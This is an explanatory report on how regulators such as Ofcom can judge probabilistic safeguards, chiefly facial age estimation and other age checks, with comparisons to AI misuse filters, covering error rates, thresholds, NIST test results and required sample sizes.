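# How regulators should judge whether a probabilistic machine-learning safeguard works: age checks and AI misuse filters

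## What a probabilistic safeguard is and how it can fail

A probabilistic safeguard is a check that decides by estimate, so it gets some decisions wrong even when it works as intended. Regulators have the most experience with age checks on websites. For example, a 17-year-old in Britain might open a pornography site, which UK law requires to keep out under-18s. The site asks for a live picture from the phone's camera, software estimates the face at 19, and the site lets the teenager in. The check has failed even though the teenager has not lied or borrowed anyone's passport and the software has not malfunctioned. An error of two years is normal for this technology. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), an evaluation of 48 suppliers for the Australian government, even the best face-estimation systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average.

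According to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, visitors completed over 69 million age checks on a sample of 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On the pornography services in the sample, face estimation accounted for 68% of the checks completed between July and November. Any such check will sometimes fail, so Ofcom can sensibly ask how often it wrongly admits children or blocks adults, and whether it makes children safer. To stop people from getting help with, say, a biological weapon, companies that run AI models now rely on software that also makes mistakes, and regulators have much less experience judging it.

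### Verification, estimation and inference

Age assurance means any method of establishing a person's age, or whether they are above an age limit. The methods start from different kinds of information.

The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British testing body that ran the Australian trial, divides age verification into three steps: finding a date of birth in a passport, database or another reliable source; checking that it belongs to the person at the screen; and telling the website the result. Photo-ID matching does the second step by comparing the photo on the document with a new picture of the user.

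In age estimation, a machine-learning model predicts a person's likely age from a physical trait, most often the face, without needing a record. Age inference uses other facts about the person or the account. In the trial's worked example, a user's name and address match an entry on the electoral roll, and because Australians can vote only from 18, the user is likely over 18. Many systems use weaker evidence, such as how and when someone uses an account.

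Different countries' documents draw the line between age estimation and age inference in different places. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1, published in December 2025, keeps the two separate. Ofcom treats inference as a broad class of estimation. Its *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists "email-based age estimation", which looks at where else someone has used an email address, among the methods that can be good enough. The Australian trial classes email signals as inference. Ofcom also uses the term "inference" when social media companies guess ages from behaviour on their own platforms, but it leaves that method off its list and has serious doubts about how well some of the models work. A rule that allowed or banned "inference" would therefore cover quite different methods depending on whose definition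 a court used.

Websites usually learn much less than the checker does. With open banking, where a user lets a bank confirm their age, the bank tells the site only whether the customer is over 18. Of the 24 verification suppliers in the Australian trial, 18 returned only a yes or no. A face estimator produces a number, usually with a range around it. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* gives the example of a user estimated at 25, give or take two years. If the supplier converts that estimate to "over 18: yes" before passing it on, the user gains some privacy, but anyone who later audits the site can't tell from the stored "yes" whether the visitor was estimated at 19 or 45.

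Verification is uncertain, like the other two methods. The best-performing verification systems in the trial still made errors of about 3% in each direction. The date of birth in a passport may be exact, but the passport can be forged or belong to an older brother, and several suppliers could not check whether a document had been reported lost or stolen.

### Two errors with confusing names

A safeguard can fail in two ways. A wrongful pass lets through someone or something it should have stopped. A wrongful block stops someone or something legitimate, or sends them to a further check. This report uses these terms for both age checks and AI filters because the usual technical terms have opposite meanings in the two fields.

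| | The safeguard lets them through | The safeguard stops them or asks for more proof |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, or harmless request | Correct pass | Wrongful block (age testers: false negative; filter builders: false positive) |
| Child, or dangerous request | Wrongful pass (age testers: false positive; filter builders: false negative) | Correct block |

The term "false positive" refers to opposite errors in age checks and misuse filters. An age check tests whether someone is an adult, so a false positive is a child who is wrongly let in, which is how Ofcom defines the term. In a misuse filter, a positive is a request flagged as dangerous. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for customers of the AI company Anthropic, therefore explains false positives as legitimate requests that the filter has blocked.

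Confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a finding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that their filter refuses 0.05% of real traffic, which they present as progress on false positives. This figure measures how rarely the filter refuses customers' requests, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. Someone trained in age testing might instead take it to mean that only one dangerous request in 2,000 gets through, which it does not measure.

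Complaints mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because an adult who is turned away knows it and can complain, while a 17-year-old who gets in has no reason to. Even the data on refusals are limited, since only six of the services in Ofcom's sample supplied figures on how many appeals they had upheld.

### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the score or estimated age at which a system changes its decision. In the opening example, the site set it at 18 and admitted a 17-year-old whose age the software estimated as 19. A threshold of 20 would have stopped the 17-year-old, but it would also have stopped a 21-year-old with the same estimate. The site has no grounds for treating the two visitors differently, so it will be wrong about one of them wherever it sets the threshold.

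The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that estimates age from faces, uses notation that can express the tradeoff between wrongful passes and wrongful blocks precisely. In *daon_001*, NIST's results page for a product of the Irish company Daon, FPR(x, y) is the share of x-year-olds whom the software estimates to be at least y years old, and FNR(x, y) is the share it estimates to be younger than y. If the legal age is 18, FPR(17, 18) is the rate of wrongful passes among 17-year-olds when the threshold is 18. Raising the threshold to 20 cannot increase that rate, because everyone estimated to be at least 20 is also estimated to be at least 18. For the same reason, raising the threshold y cannot reduce FNR(25, y), the rate of wrongful blocks among 25-year-olds.

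Sites that use face estimation often set the threshold some years above the legal age, at a "challenge age", and ask anyone who appears younger for other proof. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect estimation to enforce an exact age limit without this buffer, unless the regulator accepts a margin of error. It adds that the buffer will inevitably block some adults wrongly, and that they must have another way to gain access.

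Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, whereas a better model can lower both. A supplier that quotes a single impressive error rate may have achieved it by letting the other rise, so a regulator needs to see both rates, measured at the same threshold.

### Who was in the test

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, combines both errors but can still mislead. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people or requests that the safeguard should stop.

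Suppose a face check lets in half of all 17-year-olds and never wrongly rejects anyone over 30. If it is tested on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are 17 and the rest are over 30, it wrongly admits 50 of the 17-year-olds and makes no other mistakes. Its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Each row below applies the same check to a different mix of people.

| Share of 17-year-olds in the test | Mistakes per 1,000 people | Accuracy |
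|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 95% |
| 50% | 250 | 75% |

If b is the base rate (the share of cases the check should stop), p is the share of those cases it wrongly passes, and q is the share of all other cases it wrongly blocks, then accuracy equals 1 − (b × p + (1 − b) × q). When b is small, p has little effect on accuracy. For example, if one person in twenty is a child, an age check that lets everyone through is 95% accurate.

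The ages on each side of the limit also affect the result. If the test used ten-year-olds instead of 17-year-olds, the same check would probably look excellent, because software is much less likely to take ten-year-olds for adults. NIST's practice of reporting errors separately for each true age avoids both problems, because the error rate for 17-year-olds does not depend on how many 30-year-olds took part.

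Published figures often need this kind of explanation. The Australian trial's headline accuracy for age verification is 97.05%, but that average covers only the 2,514 tests made by mystery shoppers, people who try out a service as ordinary customers would. It excludes the other 9,420 of the 11,934 tests, which took place in schools.

The same difficulty arises on live services, where users' true ages are unknown. A pass rate alone is almost useless as a measure of accuracy. Across the services Ofcom analysed, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check were judged to be over 18, or over the challenge age where there was one. This could mean that many children were trying to get in, or that the checks were holding up many adults. Ofcom notes that the share depends partly on who faces the check and when in their visit. Ofcom also could not tell how many of the users who fell short went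 on to pass a second check.

### The same problem in AI

A misuse filter is a classifier (software that sorts things into categories) that reads requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a blocked request for Anthropic's model, Claude, to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. An access gate checks the user instead of the request, and gives some AI capabilities only to people who meet a condition such as age, identity or profession. ChatGPT has an access gate for age. A model infers whether the user is probably under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the hours of use, and when in doubt OpenAI applies the restricted teenage version (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).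 An adult wrongly placed in that version can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, which passes on a date of birth or an age prediction but not the picture (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

As with age checks, someone has to set a threshold for either device, and any threshold can harm people through wrongful blocks or missed attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's filters, describes choosing the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful blocks under fixed limits. Errors are harder to identify than in age checks, because no document settles whether a grant application is dangerous the way a birth certificate settles a person's age, and well-meaning virologists write grant applications too. Someone therefore has to decide which requests the filter should have blocked before anyone can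 count its errors.

### The model, the deployed system and the outcome

Good test results are evidence about a model, but a regulator usually also wants to know how the whole check performs in real use. Ofcom separates an age assurance "method", the underlying technology, from the "process", everything that happens between a user's arrival and the decision. Its four criteria are accuracy under laboratory conditions, robustness in real use, reliability and fairness. These distinctions matter because the same face software will do worse with a cheap camera in a dark bedroom than in a laboratory. A child may also get through with a photograph of a parent if the site has not switched on liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

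Roughly a tenth of British internet users aged 15 to 17 were still using dating services in December 2025, despite age checks meant to exclude them, and Ofcom concluded that the checks seemed to have made little difference to older teenagers. After Ofcom intervened, the services began adding challenge ages and liveness detection. Testing the face model in a laboratory would not have shown that these parts of the process were missing.

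Harm may not fall even when each deployed check works. Ofcom found signs that age checks deter children from the pornography sites that run them properly. But 47% of the pornography services that children in its research visited had no checks, and search engines helped children to find them. On social media, the proportion of children who came across any harmful content had not changed. That result is disappointing, but it is weak evidence about the technology because it covers only the first months of the new duties, relies on what children recalled in a survey, and includes platforms that check ages in very different ways. It would have been just as hard to attribute a fall to the checks alone. Misuse filters can also block a request without reducing harm, since a person blocked by one company's filter can take the request to another company's model.

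## Turning a legal duty into a standard that can be tested

Under section 81 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the law behind Britain's age checks, a website that publishes its own pornography must use age verification, age estimation or both, so that children are "not normally able" to encounter it. The check must also be "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child, but the Act sets no acceptable error rate. A site that only asks visitors to tick a box plainly fails. Without an error rate, however, it is unclear from the Act whether software that stops most 17-year-olds and admits the rest would pass. Parliament left it to Ofcom to publish guidance with examples of what does and does not qualify.

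A site must choose a kind of age check that could be highly effective, and run it so that it is highly effective in practice. It also needs an access control, Ofcom's term for a technical barrier that keeps out anyone who has not passed the check. The site must keep a written record of its methods and publish a summary.

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) applies the same standard to search engines and to services where users post material, such as social networks. A company may treat either kind of service as closed to children only if its age assurance normally keeps them out, and Ofcom interprets this as requiring highly effective checks.

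The duty can also apply to AI companies. If a tool generates pornography in response to a prompt, the Act treats whoever offers the tool as the publisher. For tools not intended to produce pornography, Ofcom suggests preventing this, and so staying outside the duty, by blocking certain words in prompts, running classifiers that catch pornographic output, removing pornography from the training data, and red-teaming (having skilled people try to defeat the safeguards). Whether a company needs an age check can therefore depend on how well its content filter works.

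### Which methods can qualify

Ofcom lists seven kinds of check that can be highly effective at establishing whether someone is 18.

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Open banking | The age a bank has on record, which it confirms with the customer's consent |
| Photo-ID matching | An identity document and a picture of the user taken when they upload it |
| Facial age estimation | The features of the user's face |
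| Mobile network check | Whether the phone's filter on adult sites is off, since networks remove it only for customers who prove they are adults |
| Credit card check | The bank's approval of the card, since British issuers give credit cards only to adults |
| Email-based estimation | Other services where the same address has appeared, such as mortgage lenders |
| Digital identity service | An earlier check, stored in a form the user can show to many sites |

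The Act excludes self-declaration, such as typing in a date of birth. Ofcom also rejects debit cards, which children can hold, and terms of service or warnings that only tell under-18s to stay away.

Using a listed method does not make a site compliant. A teenager can copy the number from a parent's credit card, so Ofcom expects the site to confirm that the card belongs to the user, perhaps by sending a one-time passcode. Sites may also use unlisted methods, including checks by a phone maker, app store or browser, but they remain responsible, and both the original check and the transfer of its result must be highly effective. Pornhub may become an early test of this rule, because Ofcom is investigating whether the device-level checks used by its owner, Aylo, meet the standard (Burt, 2026, *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*).

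### The four criteria

Once a site has chosen its method, the whole process has to satisfy four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. A high score on one does not make up for failing another. Ofcom gives the example of a method that produces very consistent results but is easy for children to get around.

Technical accuracy is how correctly a method can determine a user's age under laboratory conditions. Ofcom wants services to have evidence from "appropriate metrics". For methods that answer yes or no, it suggests the rates of wrongful passes, wrongful blocks and correct passes. For methods that estimate an age in years, its suggestions include the standard deviation, which measures how widely results scatter, and the cumulative score, which is the share of estimates within a chosen number of years of the true age. Because these two measures average over everyone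 in the test, a method could score well on them and still let in many 17-year-olds. Ofcom sets no maximum or minimum for any of these measures. The service only has to be satisfied from the results that the method can tell children from adults.

Any process that uses estimation must also have a challenge age. Ofcom takes the idea from Challenge 25, under which British shops ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for ID before selling them alcohol. In Ofcom's worked example, testing shows a significant risk that the software will overestimate a 17-year-old's age by seven years, giving 24. A challenge age of 25 catches that error. Ofcom calls this an eight-year buffer, which is correct only when counting from 17, because 25 is seven years above the legal age of 18. Ofcom also does not define "significant risk". If the software estimated one 17-year-old in ten to be 24, most people would agree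 that the site needs a challenge age above 24, but they might disagree if it were one in a thousand.

Robustness is the degree to which a method works in actual use. Developers should have tested the process in varied conditions, such as poor lighting, blurred pictures and badly positioned faces. Sites must also act against tricks that children can easily use and might reasonably be expected to try. For photo ID, this includes detecting fakes that a child could make or buy. Ofcom also suggests liveness detection, and repeated checks to catch children who borrow an adult's account. Sites must not suggest that users get around the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. An inspector can easily see whether a site has taken most of these steps. Ofcom accepts that some determined teenagers will still get through, and it is much harder to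 find out how many.

To be reliable, a check should give reproducible results, meaning that similar inputs produce similar outputs, and should draw on trustworthy evidence. Reproducibility matters because an inconsistent check might stop a child on one attempt and admit the same child on the next. A reproducible result can still be wrong, as when software always estimates a certain 17-year-old at 19. Results can also worsen over time as the people using a service come to differ from those in the training data (model drift). Ofcom therefore expects services to monitor machine-learning methods after launch, find the cause of unexpected results and retrain the model where necessary.

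For this monitoring, Ofcom suggests indicators such as the percentage of users whom the check places in the right age group and limits beyond which the service would conclude that the model had drifted. Ofcom does ask for numbers here, but the service chooses them. The first indicator is also hard to calculate on a live site because the site does not know its visitors' true ages.

Fairness is the extent to which a method avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes. Services should use models trained and tested on people who reflect the diversity of the target population, and should compare results across characteristics such as race and sex. Ofcom describes "error parity" as equal numbers of errors for different groups, but "rates" would be a better word than "numbers". If a test makes ten errors among 900 white participants and ten among 100 Black participants, the numbers are equal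 but the error rates are 1.1% and 10%.

The fairness criterion covers only the internal workings of the technology. If an adult cannot pass because she has no passport, her problem falls under Ofcom's separate principle of accessibility, which services should "consider" alongside the criteria, for example by offering several methods. This distinction affects a large number of teenagers under the planned social media ban.

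The service, its supplier or an independent laboratory can carry out the tests. A certificate, for example under the government's trust framework for digital identity services, can help a site show that it has considered the criteria, but does not prove compliance. Ofcom is right to be cautious about certificates, because a laboratory that certifies a face estimator usually doesn't know which threshold a particular site uses or whether the site has turned on liveness detection. But a site can therefore buy a certified product, follow every practical step and still not know whether Ofcom will consider its error rate low enough.

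### Other countries and the technical standards

Since December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The British government presents "highly effective" as a tougher requirement, according to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on a VPN review site. On paper it is tougher, because it describes how well the check works rather than what the company does. A platform could take every reasonable step and still miss many children. In practice the difference may be smaller, because Ofcom has turned its standard largely into a list of steps. Without a maximum error rate, it too will often have to judge a company by what it did. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has not set a required accuracy figure either.

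The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online, issued under the Digital Services Act, favour age verification for pornography and gambling and accept age estimation for some less risky services. The Commission's criteria are accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. Four of these closely match Ofcom's. Non-intrusiveness makes privacy part of the test, whereas Ofcom covers privacy in a separate part of its guidance and refers services to data protection law. The Commission's guidelines also set no maximum error rate.

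In Germany, the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) assesses individual age-check systems and publishes the ones it has judged favourably. This gives websites clearer guidance on which product to buy than they get in Britain. But a good product can perform badly on a site that sets it up carelessly, which is also why Ofcom is wary of certificates.

Regulators can also draw on technical standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 gives a common vocabulary and framework for describing age assurance systems, including their privacy and security, but leaves regulators to decide how well a system must perform for a given purpose. IEEE 2089.1, a standard for online age verification from the engineering body IEEE, grades checks by level of confidence, so a regulator could require a particular level instead of drafting its own specification. Someone would still have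 to decide which level pornography or social media calls for. That is a judgement about how much harm and inconvenience to accept, which engineers have no special authority to make.

### Whether to set a number

Companies that sell age checks asked Ofcom to consider numerical performance thresholds during consultations in December 2023 and May 2024, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. It also reports that Yoti, a British company that sells facial age estimation, welcomed Ofcom's list of methods but complained that the guidance fell short in certain areas. Evgeny Kvilinkov of Regula, which makes identity-checking software, warns of every service defining "highly effective" in its own way.

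These firms would gain from an official pass mark, which would make their products easier to sell and might shut out weaker competitors, but their argument is good. Suppose one pornography site's check wrongly passes 2% of 17-year-olds and another's wrongly passes 20%. Both sites have test results, and both declare themselves satisfied. If the second site's rate is higher because it uses a lower threshold, it also turns away fewer adults, so the vague standard gives it a commercial advantage. Ofcom can take action against that site, but has to argue from general wording that 20% is too high.

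Writing for Ofcom in a June 2026 letter about the social media ban, Griffiths (2026) made a similar argument to the government. He reported that clear law had helped companies to comply and Ofcom to enforce, and asked for regulations that were as specific as possible. He was particularly concerned with which services the ban would cover, but companies seem to need the same clarity about what they must achieve.

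When Ofcom announced the guidance, it defended its approach as "flexible, tech-neutral and future-proof". *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has also argued that countries which set strict rules for pornography sites found that the rules did not work. These are reasonable objections to making every site use the same technology, but much weaker objections to an error limit, which any technology could meet, including one that has not been invented yet.

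One better reason to hesitate is that a number means little without a prescribed test. The imaginary face check in the previous section, which let in half of all 17-year-olds, could have met a rule requiring "95% accuracy" as long as few of the people tested were 17. A useful limit would have to state the true age of the people tested, the threshold, the conditions and the maximum for each kind of error.

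It would also have to apply to the whole process. Suppose a face estimator wrongly clears a share *f* of 17-year-olds, everyone else goes on to a document check, and that check wrongly clears a share *d* of those who reach it. The share who get in is then

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*.

If *f* is 2% and *d* is 3%, the total is about 4.9%. A site could therefore buy two products that each meet a 3% limit and still let in nearly 5% of 17-year-olds.

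Circumvention is even more difficult. A laboratory limit cannot capture it, because the success rate depends on how hard children try and which tricks are going around their school at the time. Suppliers might also design their products to pass the official test and then stop improving them, although Ofcom could change the test and lower the limit as the technology improved.

None of this justifies having no number at all. Ofcom could set a maximum rate of wrongful passes in a standard test, require services to report wrongful blocks from the same test, and keep its other criteria for whatever laboratory tests don't measure. It may be heading in this direction. An Ofcom representative told the industry that numerical thresholds "may play a role, along with our criteria-based approach, over time", according to Biometric Update. After Ofcom's July 2026 report, the same publication wrote that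 the regulator appeared to be moving towards measurable performance data and certification. Until Ofcom sets such a limit, companies with an obvious interest in the outcome are deciding how many children may wrongly pass and how many adults to turn away.

Clearer rules do not always need a number, though. Ofcom had already told services in its guidance to use a challenge age with face estimation, and some dating services had not done so. No one needed to calculate an error rate to see that they had fallen short.

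### Why seven methods became four at age 16

The British government plans to ban under-16s from ten of the biggest social media platforms, starting in March 2027. In June 2026 the technology department, DSIT, asked Ofcom to assess what highly effective age assurance would look like for checking whether someone is over 16, and to consider emerging methods. Ofcom responded on 29 October with its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026).

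For the new age limit of 16, Ofcom applied the same four criteria it had used for 18 and kept four methods: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, banking checks and facial age estimation. Stanciuc reports that it dropped credit card, mobile network and email-based checks because they can only show that someone is at least 18. A 16-year-old cannot get a credit card or have the adult filter removed from a phone, and is unlikely to have given an email address to a mortgage lender. These methods would therefore wrongly block almost every 16- and 17-year-old, but they would not let in more under-16s, since anyone over 18 is also over 16. Jackson (2026) explains in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* that platforms could therefore still offer them to adults.

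Many adults will need such an option, because a platform cannot find the under-16s without establishing that everyone else is older. Some existing users may not need a new check if the platform already has accurate and reliable information about their age. Guessing age from behaviour is not on the list of checks for new users, but Ofcom sees it as a way to find under-16s who got past the first check, according to VPNLab. Ofcom also judged parental consent ineffective.

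Baker (2026), of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objects that the list leaves out age signals from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Someone who has already proved their age to one of these companies would share less data by reusing that result than by proving it again to somebody else. This is a fair point about privacy, but a signal is reliable only if the check behind it is. According to VPNLab, Ofcom found in a separate report on the same day that app stores mostly rely on the age users type in. Baker may also be too quick to conclude that the signals are ruled out, because the 2025 guidance allows system-level checks that are good enough. The government has not yet decided which checks to require, and Ofcom will consult on new guidance once ministers have put the regulations before Parliament.

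The most serious difficulty is photo ID, which VPNLab describes as central to all four methods, either as the check itself or as the fallback. Face estimation can be wrong by several years around age 16, so Ofcom recommends a challenge age here too. A 16-year-old who looks 16 will then usually have to prove their age another way.

About 94% of people in the UK aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, but around 150,000 16- and 17-year-olds have neither, according to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026), a local news report on the assessment. Stanciuc applies the 94% to 16- and 17-year-olds alone, which is probably a mistake. The UK has roughly 1.6 million people of those ages, so 150,000 would be about 9% of them, not the 6% implied by the 94% figure.

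Some of the 150,000 teenagers without ID could use a banking check, since about 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have an account. If having an account were unrelated to having ID, about 15,000 would have neither. The true figure is probably higher, and could in principle reach 150,000, because banks generally ask for identification when they open an account. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that over 100,000 could initially lose access. That estimate makes sense if few of the 150,000 can pass using a bank account or by looking old enough for the face check.

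Ofcom expects that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get online, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. According to Mysterium VPN, which sells VPNs, the government's June letter had asked Ofcom to avoid excluding people who cannot use a passport or driving licence. Australian law protects such teenagers more, because platforms there may not demand government ID without offering a reasonable alternative.

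A better face model would help only some of these teenagers. If the challenge age is well above 16, the platform will send a 16-year-old to the second check even when it estimates her age perfectly. If that check requires a passport she does not have, the platform will wrongly block her every time. Laboratory tests of the face model and the document scanner could both show excellent results without recording any of these errors.

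## Testing accuracy before deployment

Ofcom expects websites to have evidence that their age checks are accurate. For face estimation, suppliers often point to their results from NIST, the US standards institute. Developers anywhere can submit software to its Face Analysis Technology Evaluation for free. NIST runs the software on photographs that it keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Hanaoka (2025), in the NIST presentation *FATE*, counted 22 algorithms from 16 developers in ten countries by April 2025. New developers were still entering in June 2026, according to NIST's *bynn_000* (2026), the results page for an American company's first entry. Entry is voluntary, so a supplier with a weak product can choose not to enter.

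### How NIST measures accuracy

According to NIST, the evaluation uses about 11.5 million photographs, all from US government sources. Hanaoka gives the number in each set, and another NIST results page, *innovatrics_003* (2026), describes how officials took the photographs.

| Set | Photographs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams at US border crossings, often with poor lighting or the head at an angle |
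| Mugshot | 1.5 million | US police, after an arrest |
| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices, with a plain background and no glasses |

NIST knows each person's true age, so it can calculate the error in every estimate. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these errors, ignoring direction:

MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |estimated age − true age|,

where *n* is the number of photographs. If the software is three years too high for one person and one year too low for another, the MAE is two years.

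The Challenge 25 test comes closer to the decision a website must make. It measures the share of people under the legal age whom the software estimates to be 25 or older. NIST's headline figure is for 17-year-olds in the application photographs. It is the simple average of 12 rates, one each for men and women from six regions of the world, so a group with few photographs counts as much as a group with many.

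NIST also has a child online safety test for ages 13 to 16. It reports the mean absolute error (MAE) for these ages, the share of 13- to 16-year-olds whom the software correctly places in that range, and the share of 8- to 12-year-olds whom it wrongly places there. This test would suit a chat room for young teenagers, but it does not test the age limit of 16 that Australia has introduced and Britain plans. For that limit, a regulator would mainly want to know how many 15-year-olds the software takes for 16 or older, which none of the three figures measures.

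### The latest results

The German company Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongful passes, 1.7% (±1 percentage point), in the Challenge 25 test in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If a website used this software with a challenge age of 25, about 17 in every 1,000 users aged 17 would get past it, assuming they resembled the people in NIST's photographs.

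Two years earlier, the best of the six systems in the first round let through 4.7% and the worst 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Most of the improvement in the best rate had come by August 2025. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's main report on the project (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), gives a rate of 1.9% for an entry from the French company Idemia in results updated to that month. The difference between 1.9% and 1.7% is much smaller than the margin of error, so it is not good evidence that the best software improved over the next nine months.

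In the child safety test, the lowest MAE fell from 2.5 years in the first round to 1.88 years in October 2024, when Yoti led. Yoti's software apparently placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the correct age range and wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that range, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. These figures are unimpressive for one of the best systems of the time, but the range is only four years wide, so a two-year error will often put someone outside it. The American supplier ROC (2026) has since announced that it ranks first in the world for MAE at these ages.

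Different companies lead on different measures. In the May 2026 update, Entrust's Onfido software had the lowest rate of wrongful blocks yet recorded for women, 6.0%, while Dermalog did best on wrongful passes. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings also change with which ages matter most, the image resolution and the threshold. With this many rankings, a supplier that enters the test has a good chance of coming near the top of at least one.

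### Why average error is the wrong measure

Suppliers like to quote MAE because it is a single, easily understood number, but regulators can learn little from it about how many children a check will let in. Suppose two systems each estimate the ages of ten 17-year-olds. System A returns 20 every time. System B returns 17 for seven of them and 27 for the other three. Each system's errors add up to 30 years, so both have an MAE of three years.

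| Challenge age | 17-year-olds admitted by System A | 17-year-olds admitted by System B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 25 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

System A doesn't work at a threshold of 18 but works perfectly at 25, while System B makes the same three mistakes at either threshold. A third system that estimated everyone's age as 14 would also have an MAE of three years, but it would never pass a 17-year-old. MAE doesn't show the direction of the errors or how often the software makes very large ones, and a regulator needs to know both to predict wrongful passes.

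Real products differ in the same way. The figures below come from the application photographs in the results from Hanaoka and colleagues.

| Entry | MAE, ages 18 to 24 | 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Incode, second entry | 3.1 years | 5.3% |
| Ondato, first entry | 3.1 years | 10.8% |
| ROC, second entry | 3.2 years | 6.8% |
| Neurotechnology, second entry | 3.2 years | 16.9% |
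| Yoti, second entry | 3.5 years | 7.2% |

Neurotechnology's software had the same MAE as ROC's but let through two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. Yoti's had the worst MAE of the five but one of the better pass rates. The comparison is a little rough, because the two columns cover different ages and only the pass rates give all 12 groups equal weight. Still, the pass rates would have been hard to predict from the MAEs.

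Assuming that errors follow a bell curve would not have helped either. If they did, and were centred on zero, an MAE of 3.2 years would put only 2% or 3% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over. The actual rates for the two products with that MAE were 6.8% and 16.9%. NIST warns that MAE is not an appropriate measure for pass-or-fail decisions because it does not show how many errors are large overestimates.

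ROC ranks first for ages 13 to 16 by mean absolute error (MAE), but a platform that has to exclude under-16s cannot tell from this ranking how many 15-year-olds would get in.

### How many people to test

Even the right error rate is unreliable if it comes from too few people. Suppose a laboratory tests a face check on 300 17-year-olds and the check stops every one of them. The supplier will be tempted to advertise an error rate of zero. But if the true rate of wrongful passes is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent tests is

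(1 − *p*)^300.

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 tests is about 5%, so a perfect result would be surprising but not very strange. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance rises to 22%. Statisticians use a simple rule: after *n* tests without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests, that is 1%.

If the check makes three errors in 300 tests, the best estimate of its error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A product that makes three errors in a test of this size could easily be as accurate as one that makes none.

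Official tables can also be misleading on this point. NIST's tables, by Hanaoka and colleagues, list a wrongful-pass rate of "0.000 ± 0.000" for some groups of 17-year-olds. The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero whenever a test finds no errors, however few people took part, so this result doesn't show that the software is perfect. If a group had 300 people, the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

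A regulator that sets a limit on wrongful passes needs a sample large enough to reject bad products without rejecting too many good ones. Suppose the limit is 1% and the regulator wants no more than a 5% chance of approving a product whose true rate is 1%. The table shows how many errors the regulator could allow, and how often it would approve a product with a true rate of 0.5%.

| 17-year-olds tested | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
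|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 92% |

With 300 people, the test would fail nearly four out of five products whose error rate is half the legal limit. For a 1% limit, a regulator should therefore ask for about 3,000 people just under the legal age and allow 20 errors. For a 2% limit, about 1,500 people would be enough, with the same number of errors allowed. A 2% limit might be more realistic for now, because even the best software in NIST's May 2026 results let through 1.7% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. But a product that close to the limit would usually fail a test with 1,500 people. The laboratory would need about 17,000 people to have a 90% chance of showing that a true rate of 1.7% is below 2%.

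The photographs used to test an age check must be of different people. Ten photographs each of 300 teenagers are much less informative than one each of 3,000, because software that estimates a girl's age as 26 in one picture will probably do the same in the next picture of her.

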